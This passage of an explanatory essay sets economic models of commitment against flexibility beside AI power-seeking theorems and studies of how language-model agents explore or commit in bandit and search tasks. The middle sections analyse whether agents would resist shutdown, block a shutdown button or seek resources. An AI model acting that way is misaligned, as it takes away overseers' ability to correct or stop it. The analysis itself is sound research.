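A maker facing a flexible rival should be flexible too when there is little uncertainty, but rigid when there is more. Being rigid also raises the rival's profit from 267 to 275.

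One maker's rigidity helps that maker if tastes spread and helps its rival if tastes shrink. If tastes spread to 1.3, two flexible makers would move out to 1.95 on either side and earn 507 each. A rigid maker stays at 1.5, closer to most customers, and its rival moves out to 2.1 to get away from it. The rigid maker earns 543 and its rival 399. If tastes shrink to 0.3, two flexible makers would move in to 0.45 on either side, start a price war and earn only 27 each. A rigid maker stays far from the customers and earns only 2, but its rival faces little price competition and earns 152.

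The rigid maker gains 36 in the first case and loses about 25 in the second, while the flexible maker loses 108 and gains 125, respectively. The rigid maker can't lose much when tastes shrink, because two flexible makers would earn very little then.

This reverses the result for the springs. A spring owner who commits fixes its output, which is what the firms compete on, and expects a profit of 18 however uncertain demand is, while the value of waiting grows with *V*. A cider maker with a fixed recipe can still set its price after learning customers' tastes, and it also benefits when its rival moves away from it. Its expected profit rises from 179 to 273 in the table, faster than the profit from flexibility. Cong and Zhou say their result contradicts earlier work on output by the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander because firms in their model commit to a position before competing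 on price, rather than committing to output.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because firms in Dewit and Leahy's model also commit to one thing (equipment) and compete on another (output), yet uncertainty still favors waiting. In the example with equal costs, each unit of variance adds about 0.095 to a firm's expected profit if it alone invests early, but 0.115 if both firms wait. The kind of uncertainty also matters. Rigidity is profitable in the cider market because it raises profit more when tastes are wide than it lowers profit when tastes are narrow.

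Cong and Zhou's variations support this. Greater uncertainty makes rigidity less attractive if the whole range of tastes shifts toward dry or sweet without changing its width. It also does so if enough customers near the middle remain from earlier periods, because a rigid maker is then too far from a large group of buyers whether or not new customers' tastes spread out. A manager would need to know in what way demand might change, as well as how much, before treating uncertainty as a reason to be rigid.

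The two models also differ on which firm should commit. In Cong and Zhou's model, the less efficient firm is more likely to choose rigidity. An efficient firm already wins customers through its lower costs, so it gains little from a favorable position when tastes spread out, and it loses more from being stuck in the wrong position when tastes narrow. In Dewit and Leahy's model, firms commit by cutting costs, which suits the firm whose costs are already lower.

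Rigidity also works only if a rival will respond to it. Cong and Zhou use the example of Polaroid, which refused to diversify beyond instant photography. When Kodak entered that market in 1976, Polaroid sued for patent infringement and eventually forced Kodak out. The same commitment didn't help Polaroid against digital cameras, because their makers had no reason to avoid competing with film.

### Plants that take years to build

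Factories often take so long to build that a rival can respond before the first firm has finished. *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly* (Dewit and Leahy, 2006) compares investments that a firm can make immediately with those that take time. In the slow case, each firm sees whether its rival has decided to invest early, and only then does either firm decide how much to invest.

The next table uses the earlier figures for two firms with equal costs, each with an average margin of 100 before investment.

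| Standard deviation of demand | Investment is in place at once | Investment takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 27 | Both invest early | Both invest early |
| About 27 to 34 | One leads, the other waits | Both invest early |
| About 34 to 40 | Both wait | Both invest early or both wait |
| Above about 40 | Both wait | Both wait |

A firm can lead only if its rival cannot make it scale back. When investment is immediate, a follower must take the leader's large plant as given. But when construction is slow, a firm that sees its rival start can announce its own plant, and the rival then does better to build a smaller one. Waiting is also riskier, because a rival that sees the firm hold back will build a larger plant. Dewit and Leahy call early investment "defensive" when a firm invests to avoid becoming the follower and "aggressive" when it invests to lead.

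In the titanium dioxide industry, a typical plant took at least four years to go from decision to start-up, according to Ghemawat's 1984 case study. Du Pont planned a large expansion but had to revise its plans because Kerr-McGee introduced its own before Du Pont had finished. In contrast, Sony's compact disc factory in the United States was already fully operational when Philips decided whether to build one there, so Philips could no longer influence the size of Sony's factory.

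In *Resolving the Commitment vs. Flexibility Trade-Off*, Pacheco-De-Almeida, Henderson and Cool (2008) studied a larger sample, using data on the worldwide petrochemical industry from 1975 to 1995. They found that longer construction times for new plants had a considerable positive effect on investment under uncertainty. This result became less robust only when construction took extremely long. They conclude that competition may be fiercer in industries where firms build up resources slowly, and that uncertainty does not always discourage investment.

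The defensive motive would explain this pattern. If a firm that waits will face a larger rival plant years before it can open its own, uncertain demand is a weaker reason to wait. But a firm without rivals might also start early when construction is slow, to have a plant ready when customers need it. The overall effect on investment doesn't show how much came from each motive. To separate them, a researcher would want to know whether firms invested earlier after seeing competitors begin to build.

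### Competing for experience

Firms also compete for experience. When practice lowers a firm's costs, each order it wins makes it a stronger competitor later and denies the same practice to its rival, so it may be worth selling at a loss for a while. *Learning‐by‐Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) models this competition when firms can also lose what they have learned. It finds that forgetting interacts with learning rather than simply cancelling some of it. Together they can produce aggressive pricing and anything from a moderate lead to the absolute dominance of one firm.

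A simple calculation, not taken from their model, shows how forgetting can make a lead last. Suppose two new firms share ten orders a month, with one winning eight and the other two. Each firm's unit cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of its experience, until it has experience worth 50 orders. If neither forgets, the smaller firm reaches that level after 25 months, and the larger firm's cost advantage disappears.

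If both firms lose 10 percent of their experience every month, the smaller one never catches up as long as they divide the orders this way. Its experience levels off at 20 orders' worth (two a month divided by 10 percent), and its unit cost stays about 34 percent above the larger firm's. To catch up, it would need to win five orders a month, and the larger firm has good reason to cut its price to prevent that.

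The same market could also support two equal firms. If each won five orders a month, both would approach 50 and have the same low costs. Besanko and colleagues similarly find that their model can have several equilibria, so an industry's costs and demand may not determine how concentrated it becomes.

However, the larger firm keeps its advantage only while it keeps winning orders. If it raised its price and its orders fell from eight to four a month, its experience would eventually fall from 80 to 40, and its costs would start to rise. The smaller firm, now winning six orders a month, would overtake it.

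The smaller firm's disadvantage also depends on how fast firms forget. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost 4 percent of its experience a month. At that rate, the smaller firm in the example, with only two orders a month, would have experience equivalent to about 46 orders after five years, and its costs would be only 3 percent higher than its rival's. If firms forget this slowly or more slowly, forgetting alone would not keep a small competitor at a lasting disadvantage, but a steeper learning curve or one with no upper limit still could.

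## Do the power-seeking theorems survive when commitment pays?

The firms described so far wanted profit, and the only question was which path would earn more of it. The behavior of a future AI system is harder to predict because its goals are unknown too. The instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict some of that behavior without knowing the goals. It holds that some means, such as resources or open options, serve most final goals, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever its own goal is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in 2012, and much of its mathematical support comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). If most goals do favor open options, capable agents should avoid becoming as committed to anything as Ford was to the Model T.

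### What Turner and colleagues prove

The agent in the paper acts in a Markov decision process, which consists of finite sets of states and actions and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a delay reduces the value of a reward. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its size. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it always acts to maximize its total discounted reward.

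Turner and colleagues define power as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from a given state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(s) is the reward at *s*, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step, because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

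A small example shows why more options usually mean more power.

```
          ┌── left ────→ A
start ────┤
          │            ┌─→ B
          └── right ───┼─→ C
                       └─→ D
```

The agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches and maximizes its long-run average reward, so the steps on the way don't matter. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, going left gives the agent a power of 1/2, the average of a single reward. Going right gives it 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. Left is the better choice only when A is the best of the four outcomes, which happens a quarter of the time.

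Those figures depend on how the rewards are distributed, but Turner and colleagues also give an argument that does not. Suppose a reward function assigns 9 to A, 4 to B, 2 to C and 1 to D, so an agent maximizing it goes left. There are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the outcomes. In 6 of them the 9 is on A and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it is on B, C or D and the agent goes right. Turner and colleagues call the set of versions produced this way from any reward function an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many versions favor it as favor the alternative.

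The proof requires a kind of symmetry in which the right branch contains a copy of the left one. Swapping pairs of states must turn everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. In the diagram, swapping A with B is enough. Any goal that makes left best then has a partner that makes right best, so left can never be best for a majority of goals. Few environments have such exact symmetry at every step, but for agents that maximize long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues require it only between the states or cycles in which the agent could settle.

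The diagram applies to shutdown because models often represent it as a state that the agent can never leave. If A is shutdown, most goals make it optimal to go right. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost ends in a single game-over state, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of others. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise the "at least half" bound to at least three-quarters for shutdown in a toy environment. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying at once optimal for Pac-Man.

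Even in the original theory, taking the route to the more powerful state can be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first route is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the others it is a detour.

### Two units against one

The four outcomes can be relabeled to include a gain from commitment. An agent can commit its workshop to product A and make two units, or keep the workshop general and later make one unit of A, B or C. The diagram still has one outcome on the left and three on the right, so the theorem applies, and three-quarters of the ways of assigning values to the outcomes favor the general workshop.

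But half of those assignments value one unit of A above two. Some goals are like that, since one dose of a medicine may cure a patient when two would poison them, but few people would expect half of an agent's possible goals to be. Commitment is an advantage because it gets the agent more of something. Once we permute the rewards, a larger amount is no more likely to be better than a smaller one, so the advantage disappears.

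| Goals that we count | Committing is best | Staying general is best |
|---|---|---|
| Every assignment of values to the four outcomes | 25% | 75% |
| Only those that value two units of A above one | 50% | 50% |
| Two units are worth exactly twice as much as one | 67% | 33% |

The last row assumes that the values of single units are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If commitment produces *k* units instead of two, commitment is best for a share 1 − 2/(3*k*) of goals, which is more than half when *k* is above 4/3.

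The theorem is still true, because its conditions hold and most permutations favor the general workshop. The weak step is the inference from most permutations to most of the goals an agent is likely to have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find a version that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. This is a fair worry, but counting permutations can't show how hard that would be.

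In this example the agent could commit only to A, even if it valued another product more. An agent that can choose its product and expects nothing to change should always commit, because *k* units of its favorite are worth more than one. It therefore has reason to choose the general workshop only if something might change.

### A specialist and a generalist

In another invented example, an agent can make any of three products. A product's value is how well one unit of it serves the agent's goal under current conditions, and it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Before the agent makes anything, there is a probability *p* that conditions change and all three products get new random values. A specialist commits to the best product before this possible change, then makes *k* units of it after. A generalist waits until then to choose, and makes one unit of whichever product is best.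 The agent's final goal stays the same, as it does in the theorems.

The generalist always makes the best of three products, so it expects 3/4. The specialist expects

k · ((1 − p) · 3/4 + p · 1/2),

because after a change its product is no better than one picked at random. The specialist does better on average as long as

p < 3(1 − 1/k).

At a *k* of 1.2, the specialist wins if the chance of change is below one half. Above a *k* of 1.5, it wins even if change is certain, because 1.5 units of a random product are worth as much, on average, as one unit of the best product. An agent on the 80 percent experience curve would pass 1.5 after two doublings of experience, when it could make 1.56 units for what one originally cost.

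Turner and colleagues count goals instead of averaging over them, and here the two methods give slightly different answers. An agent that values its favorite product highly gains more from extra units, so it should keep specializing at a higher *p* than an agent with a mediocre favorite. When *k* is 1.2, about 88 percent of agents should specialize at a *p* of 0.4, 58 percent at 0.5 (where the averages are equal), 23 percent at 0.55, and none above about 0.57. A small error in estimating how often conditions change could therefore reverse a prediction about what most agents will do.

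Adding products helps the generalist. With *n* products, the limit on *p* becomes

(2n / (n − 1)) · (1 − 1/k).

| Number of products | With *k* at 1.2, the specialist wins while *p* is below | The specialist always wins if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 1.98 |

A larger menu raises the average value of the best product, while a randomly chosen product is still worth 1/2 on average. The same effect makes more outcomes favor the right-hand branch in Turner and colleagues' theorem, but here it is limited because no product can be worth more than 1. A specialist's two units are worth 1 on average, so it always does better on average, however many alternatives it gives up.

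This example assumes that the specialist can never retool, though retooling would often reduce the losses from its mistakes. It also assumes that the generalist sees the new values at no cost and can make any product equally well, which the evidence from factories suggests is rare.

### Options that power cannot rank

The ceiling of 1 is an assumption about how values are distributed, and such assumptions affect any prediction based on power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees, in which an agent makes a series of choices and ends at one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random. The assumptions about them are deliberately weak. No outcome is more likely than another to have a high utility, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent among all the outcomes.

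Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if such an agent, facing two options, is at least as likely to choose the one with more power. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. Power is the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles among outcomes. Tarsney compares these ranges in four ways.

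| One option gives more power than another if its range of results | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Includes the other's range and something more | Strict |
| Extends beyond the other's range in every direction | Absolute |
| Would include the other's range and more after relabeling outcomes | Weak |
| Would extend beyond it in every direction after relabeling | Strict |

Survival usually meets the first test, since by doing nothing a surviving agent could get much the same result as if it had been destroyed. Money or computing power might meet the second test if it improves the agent's chances at whatever it attempts, though Tarsney admits this idealizes a good deal.

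Specialists and generalists fail both tests. A specialist can make *k* units of A, which a generalist can't, but only the generalist can make B. The third test ranks the generalist higher, but only by relabeling "*k* units of A" as "one unit of A", the same step that removed the gain from commitment earlier. Tarsney notes that most real choices close off something the alternatives would leave open.

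A better definition of power wouldn't fix this, because Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of options and still predict what agents with random utilities will probably choose. A four-outcome version of the proof compares a veto with a boost. With the veto, an agent rules out one outcome and gets one of the other three at random. With the boost, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't predict which ability an agent will want without knowing which kind of agent it is.

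The same difference determines whether an agent should specialize. Suppose there are ten products and *k* is 1.2. If nine are worth 1 and one is worth nothing, the agent should always specialize, because its product will probably still be good after a change. If only one is worth anything, the agent should specialize only while *p* is below about 0.19. With evenly spread values, the limit was 0.37. None of the three cases favors one product over another in advance, so assuming that an agent is equally likely to want any product is not enough to predict whether it will commit.

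Tarsney thinks power predicts an agent's behavior better when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having such power is at least nearly as good as any other position, whatever the agent's utilities. The agent might sacrifice a lot to reach it, unless its prospects were already very good without it. In a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, Tarsney expects the theory to predict much less.

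That makes the case that agents will aim to end up with power stronger than the case that they will stay flexible while gaining it. An agent might have to commit heavily to one technology to overtake its rivals, as a firm may have to build a plant before its competitors do. Observers who expected a power-seeking agent to keep its options open at every stage would then misread it.

### Which goals should count?

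Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting outcomes is a bad way to predict behavior. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it can only move among harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

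If this conclusion is right, we can make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would see that those states are much alike and value them alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, outside shutdown as well as within it.

The committed workshop has the same problem. Suppose we count each arrangement of finished goods on shelves as a separate outcome, with one unit to a shelf. With six shelves, two units of A can be arranged in 15 ways, and one unit of A, B or C in 18. With eight shelves, the numbers are 28 and 24. Adding two shelves, with no other change to the workshop, makes the majority of permutations favor commitment.

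Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by permuting their goals. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that those values aren't swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible actions creates many more permutations that favor a crime, but it hardly makes a crime more likely. Similarly, an agent that has been through a good deal of moral learning might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people.

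This argument is persuasive for agents whose training gives them fairly predictable values. It is less persuasive when training leaves an agent's goal unknown, which is the situation the theorems address. Even then, we may not know which product an agent wants but still be fairly sure that it would rather have two than one.

### Open options, resources and survival

Arguments about power-seeking often combine the predictions that an agent will keep its options open, gather resources, and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds little support for this conjecture in the theorems, since an agent could also use power, as Turner and colleagues define it, to benefit people or save whales.

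In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) tests such predictions one at a time by imagining a superintelligence with random desires. How much it wants one possible world is independent of how much it wants any other. In a single choice between two acts, it is therefore equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings resources or protects its life.

In more complicated choices, the agent shows three biases. It tends to preserve its current desires in many simple cases, favors acts that lead to more choices later, and favors acts that leave less to chance. The last bias arises because an uncertain act mixes good outcomes with bad ones and so is seldom the best option. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the agent has a 38 percent chance of choosing one and a 29 percent chance of choosing another. A committed plan often has a more certain result than a flexible one, so this bias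 can work against the bias toward having more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias toward resources or survival, and uses Russian roulette to show that keeping more options open can make survival less likely. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that picks a plan and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. An agent can also gain resources by giving up options, as the agent that commits its workshop to A gives up B and C but has more goods at the end.

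An agent can even look flexible when it is fully committed. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it or wait, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, there is only a 20 percent chance that it wants the first one most, so it will probably wait. But an agent that lets four prizes go by may have settled on the fifth from the start.

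The bias toward waiting also shrinks if waiting reduces the reward. Suppose the prizes' values are independent and uniform from 0 to 1, and every remaining prize loses a tenth of its value each day. The chance that the agent should take the first prize then rises from 20 to 37 percent. If the prizes lose a fifth of their value each day, the chance is 49 percent, and the bias toward waiting nearly disappears.

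Gallow and Thorstad both distinguish what would help an agent from what it will pursue. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Thorstad could also use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, out of concern for other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't establish this.

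Gallow's own setup has a weakness, however. It assumes that an agent's desire for one world is independent of its desire for similar worlds, so an agent that wants a thousand paperclips is no more likely than any other to want two thousand. This symmetry assumption made the gain from commitment vanish, and it also removes much of the reason to gather resources. If we assume instead that most agents prefer more of what they value, the gain from commitment and the reason to gather resources both return. Dropping the symmetry assumption therefore weakens the prediction that agents will keep their options open, but strengthens the prediction that they will want resources.

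### What a committed agent still wants

Specializing can even increase an agent's power, as Turner and colleagues define it. Averaged over its possible goals, the agent that can commit only to A expects *k*/2 if it commits and 3/4 if it keeps the workshop general. Commitment therefore gives it more power when *k* is above 1.5. Between 4/3 and 1.5, commitment is the better choice for most goals but gives the agent less power. At a *k* of 1.4, for example, committing is best for 52 percent of goals, but it lowers the agent's power from 0.75 to 0.70.

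Turner and colleagues also show that an agent's power depends on its skill. They imagine an agent with an astronomical number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. The left has two final states, both easy to find. The right has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions on that side lead to the third. An optimal agent has more power on the right, but one that learns by trial and error has more power on the left, because it will almost certainly never find the two rare actions.

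With uniform rewards, an agent that initially acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, its power is 3/4, and if it could reach all five, its power would be 5/6. The agent gains power here through knowledge alone, but that knowledge is useful for many goals, while a specialist's skill may serve only one. The example supports the idea that competence matters as well as the number of options, but it doesn't show that narrow competence is enough.

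Trade can make narrow competence useful for other goals. If the specialist can exchange its *k* units of A for equal amounts of B or C, it can later have *k* units of whichever product is best, so it beats the generalist whenever *k* is above 1. If it loses a tenth of its goods in each exchange, it still does better whenever *k* is above about 1.11. This is how most people with specialized jobs can still choose from a wide range of things to buy. Trade stops helping if the change that makes A less useful to the specialist also makes everyone else stop wanting it.

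A rich agent can also avoid the choice by setting up three specialized workshops, one for each product, and running only the one that turns out best. At a *k* of 1.2, it expects 0.9 however often conditions change, compared with 0.75 for the generalist. The extra 0.15 has to cover the cost of two idle workshops, which a poor agent might be unable to afford. So an agent has to choose between commitment and flexibility mainly when resources are scarce, and one that can get the benefits of both by acquiring more resources has a reason to do so. That does not imply it would take them from anyone, since buying or building them may be cheaper.

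Commitment also doesn't make an agent willing to be switched off. In the three-product example, with *k* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.2, a specialist expects 0.84 from continuing, and a generalist expects 0.75. If shutdown leaves both with nothing, the specialist has more to lose, even though it has fewer options.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a related result without counting options. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, presents it for an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, press the button itself, or leave it alone. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent the person from pressing it, and an agent that prefers shutdown will press it. The result depends only on the agent's preference, so it applies regardless of how many plans the agent has left.

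Five of the conditions are fairly standard requirements of consistent choice and planning. The sixth is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. An agent that objected to tampering might leave the button alone even if it would rather keep working. Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once someone has made a request. Thorstad's example is a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Specializing an agent for one product doesn't determine whether it has preferences of this kind.

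An agent's goal may matter more than how strongly the agent is committed to it. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the milk, and it loses nothing by shutting down after the delivery. But on the way to the shop, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. An agent committed to making as many units of A as it can, with no deadline, would have that reason for as long as it could keep producing.

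## What trained AI agents do when they must explore or commit

The power-seeking theorems mostly describe agents that act optimally, and real agents often don't. Most AI agents in use today run on language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then from practice at tasks. Researchers have tested how these agents choose between exploring their options and committing to one, mainly with bandit problems like Posen and Levinthal's and with search games. The agents often settled on one option early, but whether that was a mistake depends on the task.

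### When settling early is right

In an invented example, an agent has a button that always gives a reward of 0.9. A second button gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one press reveals it. That press earns an average of 0.4 less than pressing the first button. The second button is probably no better than the first, so trying it raises the average reward of each later press by only 0.005. The agent should therefore try it only if more than 80 presses will remain afterwards. It should do so immediately if it has 300 presses in total, but not at all if it has 50.

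*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect with five options and noisy payoffs. The study ran two simple rules for comparison. The greedy rule always picks the option with the best average so far. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus to each option's average, and the bonus is larger for options it has tried less, so it keeps checking them. Over the first 50 choices, both rules earned 0.91 per choice, so a test that ended there would have scored them as equal. Over 300 choices, UCB earned 1.04 per choice and the greedy rule 1.01. In a quarter of its runs, the greedy rule never picked the best option again after choice 50.

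Settling early can also be harmless. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 two options that were equally likely to produce a reward. Early rewards made the models persist with one option, whereas people split their choices more evenly. The models earned about 25 rewards in 100 trials, as any strategy would in this game, so the result is no evidence that persisting hurt them.

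In other tasks the best strategy is to concentrate on the most promising option. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. The best strategy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, which wins 67.8 percent of games. Without extended reasoning (a long written working-out before each answer), GPT-5 spread its presses too thinly, choosing buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. By the end of a 15-press game, the button it pressed had about a 25 percent chance of being the biased one without extended reasoning, and a 61 percent chance with it.

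In the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, reasoning mostly helped the models draw conclusions. It cut losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every model chose its presses less well than people did.

### Small models and the effect of training

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested whether models explore when given only a description of the task and the results so far. Later papers summarize its answer as "not reliably", although GPT-4 did better with some prompts. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues investigated why, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten buttons and 50 presses, the smallest model tried four buttons on average and the other two tried six or seven. They tried hardly any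 new buttons after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only about nine.

With ten buttons, leaving some untried was a failure, because UCB did better. With twenty, the two larger models beat UCB, which uses 20 of its 50 presses to try every button once. Schmied and colleagues call this result an artifact of the short test, but an agent that really had only 50 presses would have been right to leave half the buttons untried.

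The researchers also told the largest model to calculate the UCB scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87 percent of the time. Even when it did, it usually pressed the best button it had already tried (58 percent of the time in the results section, 64 percent in the introduction) and pressed the right one only 21 percent of the time. When the researchers made it try every button first, it nearly matched UCB, so it could use information it would not have gathered by itself. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in simple grid worlds, where agents often held relevant information that their actions did not reflect.

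Studies seem to disagree about whether training makes agents explore more. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, and the share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share from 50 to 70 percent. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, it became greedier.

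| | Average reward over 300 choices | Share of choices that went to the best option | Runs that never chose the best option after choice 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen trained on rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 2% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

Before training, Qwen explored too much, picking the option with the best average in less than half of its first 50 choices, while Gemma explored too little. Training probably corrected whichever fault hurt performance more.

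The model that learned from UCB earned slightly more than its teacher but more often abandoned the best option. In UCB, the bonus for a neglected option keeps growing as the agent makes other choices, so the agent eventually returns to it. The trained model's written reasoning mostly used a formula in which the bonus depends only on how often it has tried that option. With the teacher's settings, the UCB bonus for an option tried three times rises from 0.57 at choice 50 to 0.69 at choice 300. The bonus in the model's formula stays at 0.34, so the model may never retry an option that starts badly.

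### Searching for something better

In the game *Little Alchemy 2*, players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones, up to a total of 720. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, gave four models 500 attempts each. Two versions of Llama 3.1 found 9 and 25 elements on average, and GPT-4o found 35, compared with 42 for people. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, found 177. Making the other models' choices more random helped a little, but most of the new combinations they tried produced nothing. The study compared the models with people, not with the best possible strategy, so the scores don't show how much better o1 could have done.

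*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with simple search rules. In one task, the player looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with one tall, narrow peak and seven low hills. The rule for this task spreads 80 percent of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found. With 48 queries, it reached 97 percent of the maximum on average, while GPT-5 reached 72 percent. Simple rules also scored higher than GPT-5 in a search through a branching tree (96 percent to 63) and in a logic puzzle (84 percent to 78).

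Splitting GPT-5's 48 queries among four runs and keeping the best result raised its score on the tree task from 63 to 94 percent. A single run could have made the same queries, so GPT-5 was clearly not using the best strategy. But the researchers built traps into these tasks to penalize settling early, and they ran the full GPT-5 only with minimal reasoning. More reasoning does not always help, since GPT-5 mini's score on the curve task fell from 77 to 58 percent when it reasoned for longer.

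### Tools that stop working

The payoffs in all these tasks stayed the same. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents whose tools stop working without notice. The agent schedules meetings using three groups of interchangeable tools, and only one group works at a time. The group that works can change after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. In control runs, it stays the same at the later points.

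The tools never fail at random, so the best strategy is to keep using the group that worked last and try another as soon as it fails. This wastes at most two calls per change. Calling all three groups every turn also gets the work done, but wastes 50 calls over 25 turns.

The table shows how often each model completed its task in the 25 turns after turn 40. The last two columns give a score for the whole session, calculated by multiplying the shares of calls that reached the working group after each change point. A perfect score is 1.

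| | Tasks completed, no change | Tasks completed, change to a group that had never worked | Score, usual prompt | Score, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 hedged by usually calling the working group along with one or both of the others, so it finished most tasks but wasted many calls. DeepSeek tended to commit to one group early in a session, so it did well if that group kept working and badly otherwise. The adaptive prompt told agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and switch after a failure, which is close to the best strategy. The two stronger models could follow this strategy but had not adopted it unprompted. The two weaker models barely improved with the prompt.

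Wording also affected how widely the agents spread their calls. In a version with five cloud-storage groups, GPT-5.5 called all five each turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when they presented them as rivals. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) found that models explored much more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones, even though subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the best strategy. An agent's behavior in one such test therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will explore elsewhere.

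Models can adapt well to unannounced changes in some settings. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card-sorting game in which the player must work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. Every model except DeepSeek beat the human players and came close to the best strategy. Ye's agents may have handled changes less well because they were trying to schedule meetings, whereas the player's whole task in the card game is to find the rule.

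People often stick with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it, but language models may not do this. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B for this sunk-cost effect under twelve conditions, with 160 answers in each, and found none. An agent that keeps using a broken tool may not have checked the alternatives.

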